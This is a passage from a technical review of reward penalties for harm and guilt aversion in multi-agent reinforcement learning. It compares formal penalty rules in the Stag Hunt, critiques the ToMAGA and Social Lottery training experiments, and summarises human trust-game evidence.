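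In another example, several agents want to play with the same doll. With the basic bonus, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the harm-only version, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would put it further from one of them. The harm-only version still allows an agent to harm another if it also does that other agent enough good to make up for it. The agent may also avoid finishing its task so that it never receives the penalty. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this does not happen if every step gives the agent a negative reward and future rewards count as much as present ones.

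### What would have happened otherwise

Prospects can worsen for reasons unrelated to the agent. To isolate the agent's contribution, one can compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done something else.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this idea into a formula. The designer chooses a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment. The harm h is then the expected value of

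max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

given everything known about what happened. The utility is that of the affected person. An agent that dislikes causing harm maximizes U − λh, where λ is its harm aversion.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so survival is the same. But half of the patients it kills would have recovered without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero. With λ = 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7.

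Survival rates alone cannot show this difference, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The agent needs a causal model of how each patient would have responded. Richens and colleagues prove that algorithms without counterfactual reasoning will choose harmful policies after certain changes in their environment.

A simple comparison with the default can also miss harm when someone else would otherwise have caused it. Suppose Ann steals $2 from Cleo, and Bob would have stolen it if Ann had not. Cleo would have lost the money either way, so the simple formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues provide a more complicated formula for cases where the path to the outcome matters.

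*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead bases harm on a definition of causation. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves them below a default level of utility, and if taking that action rather than another caused this outcome rather than a better one. The test for causation in *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) is to change the action in the model, hold some other facts as they actually were, and check whether the outcome changes. Bob stole nothing. If we hold that fixed and Ann leaves the money alone, Cleo keeps her $2, so Ann's theft caused the loss.

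Both approaches require the designer to choose a default, which is an action for Richens and colleagues and a level of well-being for Beckers and colleagues. If the default were the level the victim expected, the causal account would become a form of guilt that counts only let-downs the agent caused.

### The Stag Hunt under each rule

The table below shows how much each rule subtracts from the agent's payoff. Every weight is 1 except the prosocial agent's, which is w = 1/2. In the first guilt row, the partner was 90% sure that the agent would hunt stag, so the partner expected 36 from hunting stag and 29 from hunting hare. In the second guilt row, the partner was certain that the agent would hunt hare. The agent knows the partner's expectation in both rows.

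Alamdari and colleagues designed their penalty for agents that act one after another. As applied in the table, it compares the best payoff open to the partner before and after the agent chooses. That payoff is 40 at first and falls to 20 if the agent chooses hare.

| Rule | Agent hare, partner stag (30, 0) | Both hare (20, 20) | Agent stag, partner hare (0, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt, partner expected stag | 36 | 9 | 0 |
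| Guilt, partner expected hare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Prosocial reward | 15 | 0 | −15 (a bonus) |
| Considerate penalty | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Counterfactual harm, default stag | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Counterfactual harm, default hare | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both agents hunt hare, they each get 20, but the partner may have expected more. If it expected to catch a hare while the agent hunted stag, it expected 29, so the guilt penalty is 9. Inequity aversion and the prosocial reward subtract nothing. Nguyen and colleagues treat guilt aversion and inequity aversion as separate motives, citing evidence from brain stimulation in people. In one of their grid games, the guilt-averse agents learned to cooperate faster.

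Inequity aversion also penalizes an agent that hunts stag and is abandoned. This makes stag hunting riskier. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, stag is the better choice when

p > (20 + 30α) / (30 + 30α + 30β)

With no inequity aversion, the threshold is 67%. It falls to 33% if the agent only dislikes being ahead (β = 1) and rises to 83% if it only dislikes being behind (α = 1). Hughes and colleagues got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, which would put the threshold here at 94%. Disliking being behind can help in Harvest, where agents can fine one another, but in a one-shot Stag Hunt it only makes cooperation harder.

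A penalty for counterfactual harm, with stag as the default, can remove the hare equilibrium. If the partner hunts hare, the agent gets 20 − 10λ from hare and 0 from stag, so stag is better when λ is above 2. This threshold equals the lowest one for θ in Nguyen and colleagues' condition, but the counterfactual incentive does not weaken as the partner's expectations fall.

The disadvantage is that the penalty depends on the default, and it is zero in every outcome if the default is hare. A designer who can choose stag as the default already knows which action the agent should learn, and could reward that action directly.

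### A victim who expected nothing

Suppose Cleo has $2 and Ann can take it, with nobody else involved. Cleo has been robbed so often that she expects to lose the money. If Ann knows this, φ is zero and so is her guilt penalty, so she steals no matter how high her guilt sensitivity is, even though the theft leaves Cleo $2 worse off.

Some outcome-based terms do not prevent the theft either. If Ann is inequity-averse, stealing gives her 2 − 2β and leaving the money gives her −2α, because Cleo would then have more than she does. Ann therefore steals unless β is greater than 1 + α. A prosocial Ann with w = 1/2 is indifferent, since the theft moves $2 from Cleo to Ann without changing the total.

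Counterfactual harm gives the intuitive answer. If the default is to leave the money alone, the harm is 2, and Ann abstains if λ is above 1. A considerate penalty has the same effect, because Cleo's prospects fall from 2 to 0. In the causal account, the theft is a harm as long as the default level is what Cleo had rather than what she expected.

A guilt penalty is weakest for victims who are used to bad treatment. The adjustment that keeps low earners from counting as victims in Harvest also lowers the penalty for an agent whose past behavior caused its victims' low expectations.

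### Broken promises and bad luck

Expectations matter more when an agent has made a promise. Suppose Ann has $10, tells Bob she will give him $5, and then keeps all $10. If Bob believed her, the guilt penalty is 5θ. If she had made no promise and he expected nothing, the guilt penalty would be zero. The inequity penalty is 10β in both cases because the final payoffs are the same.

Counterfactual harm is also the same in both cases if the default is for Ann to keep her own money. It is zero because she has only failed to benefit Bob. A designer could instead make keeping the promise the default, which would give a harm of 5. But the designer would then need a rule for recognizing promises, including implied ones, whereas guilt aversion only requires knowing what Bob expected.

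Comparing a partner's payoff with what it expected also accounts for luck, because the expectation reflects the odds. A partner that gets 5 from a gamble has reason to be disappointed if the gamble was worth 20 on average, but not if it was worth 5. Inequity aversion can penalize an agent simply because two fair draws came out differently. This would happen often in Mehta and Shah's lottery, where the two agents' risky payoffs are independent.

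Mehta and Shah's penalty falls between belief-based and outcome-based penalties, because its baseline, the lottery's average payoff, is a mathematical expectation but not a belief. The penalty applies only after a risky choice, so the chooser is never penalized for taking the safe payment. In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's theory, taking the safe payment can also let down a partner who expected the gamble. Mehta and Shah's rule therefore gives the chooser an even stronger reason to play safe.

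### When believed and actual harm differ

An agent can let its partner down without realizing it, or believe it has when it has not. The table gives an example of each combination, again with weights of 1. Harm here means the partner received less than it actually expected.

| Case | What happens | Partner really expected | φ | Partner gets | Guilt penalty | Inequity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
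| Harm noticed | Agent hare, partner stag | 36 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 30 |
| Harm unnoticed | Agent hare, partner stag | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Harm imagined | Both hare | 20 | 29 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| No harm, none believed | Agent stag, partner hare | 29 | 29 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Failing to notice harm is the more serious error for a guilt-averse agent, because training then does not discourage the harm. Inequity aversion still penalizes the agent in this example, since the payoffs are unequal whatever the agent believes. But it would not penalize the agent if letting the other down left both with the same payoff.

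When an agent only imagines that it harmed someone, a belief-based penalty needlessly reduces its reward. The penalty can still be useful, for example when an outdated belief about a partner's hopes leads two hare hunters to try stag. An outcome-based penalty cannot have this effect if it depends only on the payoffs of a joint hare hunt and those payoffs are equal.

In the last row, inequity aversion wrongly penalizes an agent that did what its partner hoped for. The agent earned nothing, and it loses 30 for earning less than its partner.

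Outcome-based penalties avoid errors about beliefs only if the agent knows the actual payoffs. When Mohamed and colleagues let each agent see only the area around itself, their inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating. Estimates of current rewards were as accurate as before, but estimates of future earnings were misleading, so agents reacted to inequalities that did not exist, just as a guilt-averse agent can react to harm it only imagined.

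### What an agent needs to know, and what others can check

Prosocial rewards and inequity aversion require the agent to know its partner's payoff. This is easy to supply in a simulation, but Mohamed and colleagues point out that it is rarely available elsewhere. Manufacturers of self-driving cars, for example, have no reason to share their cars' reward signals with each other. Mohamed and colleagues' agents, like Bussmann and colleagues' robot, instead use their own experience of reward to judge how others are doing.

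In one test, two of five Cleanup agents valued apples twice as much as the others, a difference this method cannot detect. The agents still cooperated, but no method gave those two more apples, even when the agents could see everyone's true rewards. Demir and colleagues' agents instead tell nearby agents how well they are doing and pass on what they have heard about others, an approach that requires honest reports.

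The considerate penalty requires estimates of what others will be able to achieve, and Alamdari and colleagues leave open how an agent would obtain realistic ones. Calculating counterfactual harm requires a causal model, which is trivial to obtain in the Stag Hunt, where the payoff table contains every alternative, but very hard to obtain in medicine. If the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues can still calculate an upper limit on the harm.

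A guilt penalty is also harder to audit because it depends on the partner's expectation as well as its payoff. An outsider can recalculate every inequity penalty from a record of everyone's payoffs. A record of the agent's beliefs would also let the outsider check the arithmetic of a guilt penalty, but not whether the partner really expected φ. Counterfactual harm is open to dispute too, but the designer can write down the model and the default in advance for others to examine.

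A designer could combine the two approaches by using the higher of φ and the payoff under a default action as the baseline. When Ann robs Cleo, who expected nothing, the baseline is the $2 Cleo would have kept. When Ann breaks her promise to Bob, the baseline is the $5 he expected. Underestimating φ could not lower the baseline below the default payoff, but overestimating φ would still penalize the agent for imagined harm.

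## Training experiments with guilt-averse agents

Only two groups appear to have trained learning agents with a let-down penalty. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues tested ToMAGA, whose penalty depends on beliefs, in several versions of the Stag Hunt. They wanted their agents to cooperate more. Mehta and Shah published the second study in August 2026, using a penalty that doesn't depend on beliefs to try to make agents about as cautious as people in a game of safe payouts and lotteries.

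The ToMAGA experiments make seven comparisons, and only three of them change one thing at a time:

| Experiment | ToMAGA compared with | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot Stag Hunt | guilt-averse agents with a frozen second-order belief | belief updating |
| Tournament | Pavlov agents, which follow a simple rule | the whole method |
| Tournament | agents with the same belief model but no guilt | the guilt penalty |
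| Grid | selfish learners | penalty, beliefs and labels |
| Grid | inequity-averse learners | kind and size of penalty, beliefs and labels |
| Grid | guilt-averse agents with a frozen second-order belief | belief updating |
| Island | agents with only an exploration bonus | penalty, beliefs and labels |

### The one-shot Stag Hunt

In the first experiment, pairs of agents played the one-shot Stag Hunt with payoffs of 40, 30, 20 and 0. Nguyen and colleagues varied each agent's initial probability of hunting stag, let the pair play for 500 steps, and then recorded the first agent's probability of hunting stag. Some pairs were ToMAGAs, and the others were guilt-averse agents that never updated their second-order belief, b₂, so their estimate of what the partner expected of them stayed the same however they behaved. Every agent had a guilt sensitivity of 200.

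The ToMAGAs ended up hunting stag more often. The difference was greatest when both agents were initially unlikely to hunt stag. Nguyen and colleagues show this in two heat maps but give no overall percentage and no result for selfish agents in this experiment. In theory, selfish agents that learn at equal speed would end up hunting stag from only about 22% of starting points.

With θ at 200, the penalty is much larger than the payoffs. Suppose φ is 27.6 and an agent hunts hare while its partner hunts stag. The penalty is 5,520, so the shaped reward is −5,490. With a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, one such round lowers the agent's value for hunting hare from 30 to about −520. An agent that usually picks the higher-valued action would then rarely hunt hare again.

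A penalty this large works almost like a ban on abandoning a stag hunter, and the exact value of φ hardly matters, since the penalty would be 1,000 even if φ were only 5. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well guilt aversion works at moderate strength. If agents have correct beliefs and θ is 200, stag becomes the better choice once both hunt it more than 1% of the time, compared with 39% if θ is 1. Runs with θ between 1 and 20 would have been a much harder test of the belief model.

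The advantage of updating b₂ is also somewhat surprising, because a frozen belief can help in this game. Suppose b₂ is frozen at 0.1 and the agent becomes sure that its partner hunts hare. Then φ is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, so a joint hare hunt lets the partner down by 1. With θ = 200, the agent's shaped reward is 20 − 200 = −180, while hunting stag would give it 0. Any b₂ frozen above 0.01 gives the agent a lasting reason to try stag. In a ToMAGA whose b₂ is updated, b₂ falls toward zero if the agent keeps hunting hare, and the penalty disappears.

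The reported result would make sense if the frozen belief was at or very near zero. Nguyen and colleagues do not give its value, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from tracking the partner's expectations and how much from an unhelpful starting value.

### The tournament

In the second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used groups of agents and paired them at random in each round to play a Stag Hunt. Each agent received a reward of 5 if both hunted stag and 2 if both hunted hare. If only one hunted stag, it received 1 and the other agent received 4. The researchers measured the average reward over the last 100 of 5,000 rounds.

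They compared ToMAGAs with Pavlov agents, which follow a version of the rule "win–stay, lose–shift". A Pavlov agent becomes more likely to hunt stag after it and its partner choose the same action, and less likely after they choose differently. Two Pavlov agents that both hunt hare therefore become more likely to hunt stag. Groups of only ToMAGAs earned more than groups of only Pavlov agents. Adding one ToMAGA to a small group of Pavlov agents also raised the group's reward. A single ToMAGA's influence should fade as the group grows, because each Pavlov agent meets it in a third of its rounds in a group of four, but in only about one round in twenty in a group of twenty.

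The most informative comparison is with agents that had ToMAGA's belief model but no guilt penalty. As groups grew, these agents converged much more slowly than the ToMAGAs and were earning less after 5,000 rounds. This is the only ToMAGA experiment that removes guilt and changes nothing else, and it supports the claim that the penalty itself speeds up cooperation. It doesn't show whether the agents without guilt would have caught up with more rounds.

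The payoffs also made this game easier than the first one. A selfish agent does better by hunting stag if its partner does so more than half the time, compared with two thirds of the time in the first game. A player who leaves either equilibrium alone loses 1, so neither is risk-dominant, whereas hunting hare usually is. For stag to be better whatever the partner does, θ only has to exceed (2 − 1)/(4 − 2), or 1/2, whereas in the first game it had to exceed 2 even in the best case. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the θ they used in the tournament.

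### The grid version

In the third experiment, two agents moved around a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles, two stationary hares and a moving stag. At each step, an agent could move in one of four directions or stay still. To catch the stag, both agents had to reach its square at the same time, and each then got a reward of 4. An agent that caught a hare alone got 3 and its partner got nothing. If both caught hares at the same time, each got 2. The episode ended at the first catch or when time ran out.

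These payoffs are a tenth of those in the one-shot game, so the incentives are the same. But an agent must now learn a sequence of moves, and catching the stag requires good timing from both agents. Nguyen and colleagues trained four kinds of agents with PPO, starting them either near the stag or near the hares:

| Agents | Starting near the stag | Starting near the hares |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | did not learn to cooperate | learned to catch hares very early |
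| Inequity-averse | learned to cooperate | learned to cooperate, but more slowly than either guilt-averse type |
| Guilt-averse, b₂ frozen | about the same as the inequity-averse agents | faster than the inequity-averse agents |
| ToMAGA | about the same as the inequity-averse agents | fastest |

Nguyen and colleagues had presented this experiment and the one-shot game at a workshop earlier in 2020, with training curves that covered 10,000 iterations.

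The selfish agents failed in both positions, which shows that the game was hard for an ordinary learner. The social terms clearly made a difference, but it is less clear why the guilt-averse agents were faster than the inequity-averse ones.

One possible reason is the size of the penalties. Nguyen and colleagues give neither θ nor the two inequity weights for this experiment. A dislike of being ahead makes stag hunting more attractive, while a dislike of being behind makes it less attractive, so different weights could have made the inequity-averse agents perform much better. Nguyen and colleagues also did not test the prosocial agents of Peysakhovich and Lerer, which need no beliefs.

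Another possible reason is that the guilt-averse agents received labels after each episode identifying who had hunted the stag, while the selfish and inequity-averse agents learned only from rewards. A designer who can supply such labels already knows what the agents are supposed to learn.

Agents with a frozen b₂ could not learn what their partner expected of them, yet they matched ToMAGA when they started near the stag and came second when they started near the hares. Most of the improvement over selfish learners therefore seems to come from the penalty, with belief updating adding some speed in the harder starting position. This suggests that a designer who wants cooperation in a Stag Hunt may not need a reliable belief model. The results are weaker support for the idea that guilt works because of theory of mind.

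### The Island games

The last experiments used a simulated island where agents can collect treasure or fight a beast. The main version has two agents on a 10 × 10 grid. A piece of treasure gives a reward of 10 to the agent that collects it, and killing the beast gives a reward of 300. The beast can also attack, and both the agents and the beast die when they run out of energy. Two agents that attack together kill the beast sooner and are less likely to die.

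Nguyen and colleagues started from EDTI, a method that Tonghan Wang and colleagues published in 2020. EDTI gives agents an extra reward for exploring situations in which they influence one another. One team of agents used EDTI alone, and the other added ToMAGA's belief model and guilt penalty.

To show what the agents were doing, Nguyen and colleagues first kept the beast still in one corner and put two pieces of treasure in the opposite corner. Both teams began by collecting treasure. The team with beliefs and guilt learned sooner to attack the beast together. In the team without them, one agent found and attacked the beast before the other. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the guilt-averse team's more even behaviour to its members trying to meet each other's expectations, but the evidence is a set of maps of the cells each agent visited. The guilt-averse team also did better when the beast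 could move and in a four-agent version called Large-Island.

These results do not isolate the effect of the guilt penalty, because Nguyen and colleagues added it together with the belief model and the label, which tells an agent after every episode whether it and its partners attacked the beast. Agents trained with EDTI alone did not get this information. A small bonus for attacking the beast might have produced the same improvement, and a team with that bonus would have been easy to train for comparison.

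The Island is also difficult for a different reason than a Stag Hunt. In the grid game, hunting hare is tempting because it gives a reward of 3 without a partner, while a joint stag hunt gives 4. On the Island, the beast is worth thirty times as much as a piece of treasure, so an agent that knows how to kill it has little reason to prefer treasure, apart from the danger. The hard part is discovering the beast and learning to fight it, so faster learning here may reflect better exploration more than a change in what the agents prefer.

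Nguyen and colleagues report almost all their results as curves and heat maps. They give no table of final scores and do not say in the text how many training runs each curve is based on. Multi-agent learning results can vary a lot between runs, especially in games with two equilibria, where a few lucky early encounters can decide which equilibrium a pair reaches.

A better-controlled test in the grid game would compare four kinds of agents: those with both the guilt penalty and belief updating, those with only one of the two, and those with neither. All four would receive the same labels, and each kind would run many times at several values of θ. Comparing them with a team trained on a simpler prosocial reward would show whether guilt offers anything that reward does not.

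### Happiness ratings from a responsibility experiment

Mehta and Shah wanted to measure people's guilt and use the result as the weight w on an agent's penalty, instead of setting w by hand.

Their data came from an experiment described in full in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (Gädeke, Willems and colleagues, 2026). Participants repeatedly chose between a guaranteed amount of money and a lottery with two equally likely results. In some trials they chose only for themselves, and in others they chose for themselves and a partner, or the partner chose for both. When someone chose the lottery for both players, each player's result was drawn separately, so one could win while the other lost. Every two trials, participants rated how happy they were.

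Participants first met their partner and played a friendly drawing game meant to make them care about each other. The partner's choices actually came from an algorithm that took the lottery whenever its average payout was higher than the safe amount. Gädeke and colleagues acknowledge this deception as a limitation.

Participants were less happy when their partner got the bad lottery result, and the drop was larger when the participants had chosen the lottery. Gädeke and colleagues call this extra drop the guilt effect. They found it in a first study with 40 people (p = 0.0004) and in a second with 44 people in a brain scanner (p = 0.0045). They did not ask participants to name what they felt, so some of the effect could be empathy or a sense of failure.

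The public dataset, called SoDec, has 40 people from the scanner study. Mehta and Shah counted the outcomes of each type between one happiness rating and the next, and then fitted a linear regression:

change in happiness = constant + Σ (effect of outcome type × number of such outcomes) + participant's own constant + error

They defined the guilt weight as the difference between two of these effects:

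w = effect of a partner's bad result when the partner chose − effect of a partner's bad result when the participant chose

A positive w means people felt worse about a partner's bad result when they were responsible for it. The estimate was 1.118 points on a 100-point happiness scale, with a standard error of 7.39. A 95% interval would run from about −13 to 16, and the one-sided p-value is 0.44, so the regression on its own gives almost no evidence that w is above zero. The paper's title describes the guilt as "neurally grounded", but Mehta and Shah used no brain data, only the choices and happiness ratings.

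### The Social Lottery

Mehta and Shah then built a game called the Social Lottery. Two agents take turns choosing between a safe payout and a lottery for both of them, over 20 rounds. Each agent sees the safe payout, the two possible lottery results and whether it is its turn to choose. The chooser's shaped reward is

(own payoff − w × shortfall) / 30

The shortfall is how far the partner's payoff falls below the lottery's average, and it counts only if the chooser took the lottery. The partner receives its own payoff divided by 30.

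If a lottery is equally likely to pay s more or s less than its average, the partner falls short by s half the time, so the expected penalty for choosing the lottery is w × s/2. Mehta and Shah drew s from a distribution centred on 15. With s = 15 and w = 1.118, the expected penalty is 8.4, so an agent that maximizes its shaped reward should take the lottery only if the lottery's average payout exceeds the safe payout by more than 8.4.

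For example, suppose an agent must choose between a safe 10 and a lottery that pays 0 or 30. The lottery pays 15 on average, but the penalty reduces its value to the chooser to 6.6, so the chooser takes the safe 10. Both agents then get 5 less on average than they would from the lottery. One would expect this kind of loss from Battigalli and Dufwenberg's example of a choice between a safe payment and a better gamble.

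In the Social Lottery, both agents face the same odds, so a selfish agent that picks the option with the higher average payoff also does what is best for its partner on average. The game is therefore not a social dilemma. The penalty can reduce the risk of a bad result and make the two agents' payoffs more equal, but it cannot raise the average payoff of agents that already pick the better option. Unlike the ToMAGA experiments, this study cannot show whether guilt helps agents cooperate.

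Mehta and Shah trained one pair of PPO agents for each of four weights, using the same training settings for all four pairs. Each pair played 20,000 training episodes and then 1,000 test episodes, in which the agents always took the action to which their policy gave the highest probability. "Divergence" in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agents' split between safe and risky choices is from the human split. It is zero if the two are identical.

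| Condition | w | Expected penalty at s = 15 | Rate of safe choices | Divergence from people | Reported welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.4717 | 22.7 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.150 | 0.3097 | 20.4 |
| "Oracle" | 1 | 7.5 | 0.398 | 0.0153 | 20.1 |
| Calibrated | 1.118 | 8.4 | 0.459 | 0.0012 | 18.4 |
| People choosing for two | – | – | 0.484 | – | – |

The calibrated agents came closest to the human rate. They also had the smallest difference between the two agents' total rewards, 1.6, compared with 2.5 for agents without a penalty. Mehta and Shah conclude that the size of a human moral signal can guide reward design better than a hand-chosen weight.

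### How much of the welfare loss is real

Reported welfare is 19% lower for the calibrated agents than for the agents without a penalty. Most of this difference appears to be the penalty itself. Mehta and Shah define welfare as "episode-summed return", which in reinforcement learning normally means the sum of the rewards an agent trains on, and here those rewards include the penalty.

The Uniform condition results support this reading. These agents made only about one more safe choice per episode than the agents without a penalty, but their welfare was 2.3 lower. At s = 15, an agent with w = 0.5 should turn down a lottery only if its average payout is less than 3.75 above the safe payout. Doing so once lowers the pair's combined payout by at most 7.5, or 0.25 after dividing by 30. The total penalty was 2.1 per episode, nearly all of the drop in welfare.

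The penalty total is also in the same units as welfare. With an average penalty of 3.75 in each of 17 risky rounds, the total is about 64, and dividing by 30 gives the 2.1 that Mehta and Shah report. Adding the penalties back gives an estimate of what the agents actually earned:

| Condition | Reported welfare | Total penalty | Estimated material payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22.7 | 0 | 22.7 |
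| Uniform | 20.4 | 2.1 | 22.5 |
| "Oracle" | 20.1 | 3.1 | 23.2 |
| Calibrated | 18.4 | 2.9 | 21.3 |

On this estimate, the calibrated agents earned about 6% less than the agents without a penalty. They switched from the lottery to the safe payout in about seven rounds per episode, and each agent lost roughly 3 per switch.

The "Oracle" agents seem to have earned slightly more than the agents without a penalty. A penalty cannot increase earnings in this game if the unpenalised agents have learned to choose well, so either they had not learned to or the difference of 0.5 is within the noise. The calibrated agents' loss is not much larger than 0.5, so the 6% figure is uncertain too.

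### Whether the match with people means anything

The divergence measure depends only on the overall rate of safe choices, so it does not show whether the agents chose safe in the same situations as people did. An agent that ignored every offer and chose safe at random 48.4% of the time would score a perfect zero.

Guilt also seems unlikely to have produced the human rate. In the scanner study, Gädeke and colleagues found no difference in how often participants took the lottery for themselves alone versus for themselves and a partner (p = 0.82). In the first study, participants were slightly more careful when choosing for two, but the measures of risk aversion gave mixed results. Participants apparently felt worse after harming their partner, but they were not clearly more cautious beforehand.

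Someone with no guilt could have chosen the safe option about as often as the human participants, who chose it 48.4% of the time. Gädeke and colleagues list the amounts they used, and these show that the lottery had a higher average than the safe option in half of the cases, a lower average in 40%, and the same average in 10%. A person who always took the higher average, without considering the partner, would therefore choose the safe option between 40% and 50% of the time.

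Agents without a penalty chose the safe option only 10% of the time, so either the lotteries in the Social Lottery were usually the better offer or these agents had not learned to avoid the bad ones. Mehta and Shah drew safe payouts and lottery averages from their separate distributions in the human data, so the agents did not face the same pairs of options as people did. The agents needed a large penalty to choose the safe option about half the time, a rate people reached with a different set of choices and probably for different reasons.

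The weight's units are also a problem. In the regression, w is a number of happiness points per bad outcome, but in the reward function it is the payoff an agent loses per unit of its partner's shortfall, and nothing connects the two. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, the same feelings would have given a w of 0.11. The expected penalty at s = 15 would then have been about 0.8 instead of 8.4, and the agents would have behaved much like those without a penalty.

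A ratio would avoid this problem. Gädeke and colleagues fitted a model in which happiness depends on how far each player's lottery result was above or below the lottery's average, both measured in money. Dividing the effect of the partner's result by the effect of the participant's own result gives a number without units, which a designer could use in a reward function. Participants' own results affected their happiness more than their partner's did, so the ratio would probably be below 1. This method would still treat pleasant surprises the same as the unpleasant ones that a guilt penalty is limited to.

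Mehta and Shah acknowledge that their estimate is not statistically significant and say they treat it "as a prior on penalty magnitude, not as a stand-alone hypothesis test". Starting with an uncertain estimate is reasonable, and the stronger results of Gädeke and colleagues suggest that the sign is right. But a prior is normally a range of plausible values, and Mehta and Shah trained agents only on the central value. Weights one standard error below and above it are about −6 and 8.5. An agent with a weight of −6 would earn extra reward when its partner did badly. With a weight of 8.5, the expected penalty at s = 15 would be 64, and the agent would hardly ever take a lottery.

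The comparison with hand-picked weights is also limited because it included only two, 0.5 and 1. The rate of safe choices rose with w in all four conditions, and the calibrated weight, 1.118, was the largest tested. If the rate kept rising as it did between 1 and 1.118, a weight of about 1.17 would match the human rate exactly. A designer who tuned w by hand could have matched people at least as well as the calibrated weight did. Mehta and Shah recommend that designers "sweep less and measure more", but they cannot show that measuring is better without a finer sweep.

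They also trained each condition only once, with a single random seed. The 1,000 test episodes measure how consistently one trained pair behaves, not how much results would vary between pairs trained the same way. At s = 15, the expected penalties for the "Oracle" and calibrated agents are only 0.9 apart, and their safe rates differ by six percentage points, a gap that could easily change with another seed. Training took about an hour per condition on one processor, so ten runs of each would have taken about 40 hours.

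The agents hold no beliefs about each other, so the study provides no evidence about belief-based guilt. Its more useful contribution is the question of how to choose the size of a penalty, which Nguyen and colleagues did not address when they set θ to 200.

### Other training studies

As of December 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated ToMAGA, and no other study seems to have trained agents with a belief-based guilt penalty. Nguyen and colleagues published the full version in November 2020, and six years is a long time in a fast-moving field. Mehta and Shah's study is too recent for the lack of a replication to mean much.

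Several papers use "guilt" for something else. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) follows Hughes and colleagues in using it for the dislike of being ahead. It objects that this form of guilt treats a cooperator and a defector alike if they earn the same reward. In its method, each agent scales every other agent's reward by an estimate of that agent's impact on the environment, then compares the result with its own reward. Agents trained this way earned more as a group in Cleanup and Harvest than ordinary inequity-averse agents, but they did not estimate what anyone expected. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) recommends building guilt into artificial agents, based on simulations of evolving populations, but it did not train any learning agents.

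Mohamed and colleagues came closest to a let-down penalty in October 2026, although guilt was not their subject. In one of their methods, each agent applies its own reward model and value function to what another agent sees and does. It then calculates how much better or worse each step went for the other agent than the value function had predicted:

score = estimated reward + γ × estimated value of the next state − estimated value of the current state

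A negative score means that the other agent fared worse than the first agent would have expected in its place, which is close to a let-down. Unlike guilt aversion, the method counts pleasant surprises as well as disappointments, and it uses the scores to adjust how strongly the agent learns from each action and subtracts nothing from the reward. It still supported cooperation when agents could see only part of their surroundings.

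This would become a kind of guilt penalty, with no need for labels or a payoff table, if it kept only the negative scores that the agent's own actions caused. The penalty would still depend on the agent's own expectation rather than its partner's. Mohamed and colleagues tested their method in games with up to several agents and long sequences of actions, so their environments would be a good place to try the penalty.

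## Experiments on guilt aversion in people

Experiments on people can help a designer decide whether a guilt penalty should depend on beliefs and how large it should be. If people respond only to payoffs, a penalty based on outcomes imitates them just as well and needs no beliefs. If they also respond to what others expect, the strength of that response suggests a realistic size for θ, which Nguyen and colleagues set to 200. The happiness ratings that Mehta and Shah used don't help with either question, because they show how people felt about a partner's bad result, not what they thought the partner had expected.

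Most of the evidence comes from the trust game and the dictator game. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval (2023) report in *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games* that these two games account for 77% of the published experiments on guilt aversion that use psychological game theory.

### Promises in a trust game

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had pairs of students play a trust game once. Player A could choose Out, which paid both players $5, or In. If A chose In, player B could either keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid A $12 unless it came up 1, so rolling paid A $10 on average. As in the game from Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey, a player A who got nothing could not tell whether B had rolled.

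After everyone had chosen, the As guessed what share of the Bs had rolled. The Bs then guessed the average guess of the As who had chosen In, which measured the Bs' second-order beliefs. A guess within five percentage points earned $5. If B thinks A expected a roll with probability τ, then B believes A's expected payoff φ was 10τ. A guilt-averse B rolls when 14 − 10θτ is less than 10, or when θτ is above 0.4. Bs who report a higher τ should therefore roll more often.

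| Treatment | Bs who rolled | Average guess of Bs who rolled | Average guess of Bs who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 20 of 45 (44%) | 54% | 40% |
| B could write to A | 28 of 42 (67%) | 73% | 45% |
| A could write to B | 18 of 46 (39%) | 70% | 50% |

In every treatment, the Bs who rolled made higher guesses than those who didn't, as guilt aversion predicts. Messages from B raised the share of pairs in which A trusted and B rolled from 20% to 50%. When Charness and Dufwenberg increased the payment for Out to $7 each, messages from B still increased rolling, from 25% to 49%.

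These figures allow a rough estimate of θ. Without messages, the average guess was 46%, so a typical B would roll only if their θ were above about 0.87. Slightly fewer than half of the Bs rolled, so if guilt were the only motive for rolling, the median θ would be a little below 0.9. Any other motive for rolling would lower this estimate.

Most of the effect of messages came from promises. Among the Bs who could write, 79% of those who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of the rest. Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to the effect of promises on expectations. But the Bs who promised guessed only 63% on average, against 55% for the others. That difference lowers the θ needed for rolling from 0.73 to 0.63, so it would explain the gap in behaviour only if nearly half of all Bs had a θ in this narrow range. The guesses may understate the effect of promises on beliefs, because they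 were about the As in general, not the A who had read the promise. Bs who already planned to roll were also probably more willing to promise it.

The results with messages from A are harder to reconcile with guilt aversion. When A could send a message, the Bs' average guess was about 58%, 12 points higher than without messages, but slightly fewer Bs rolled.

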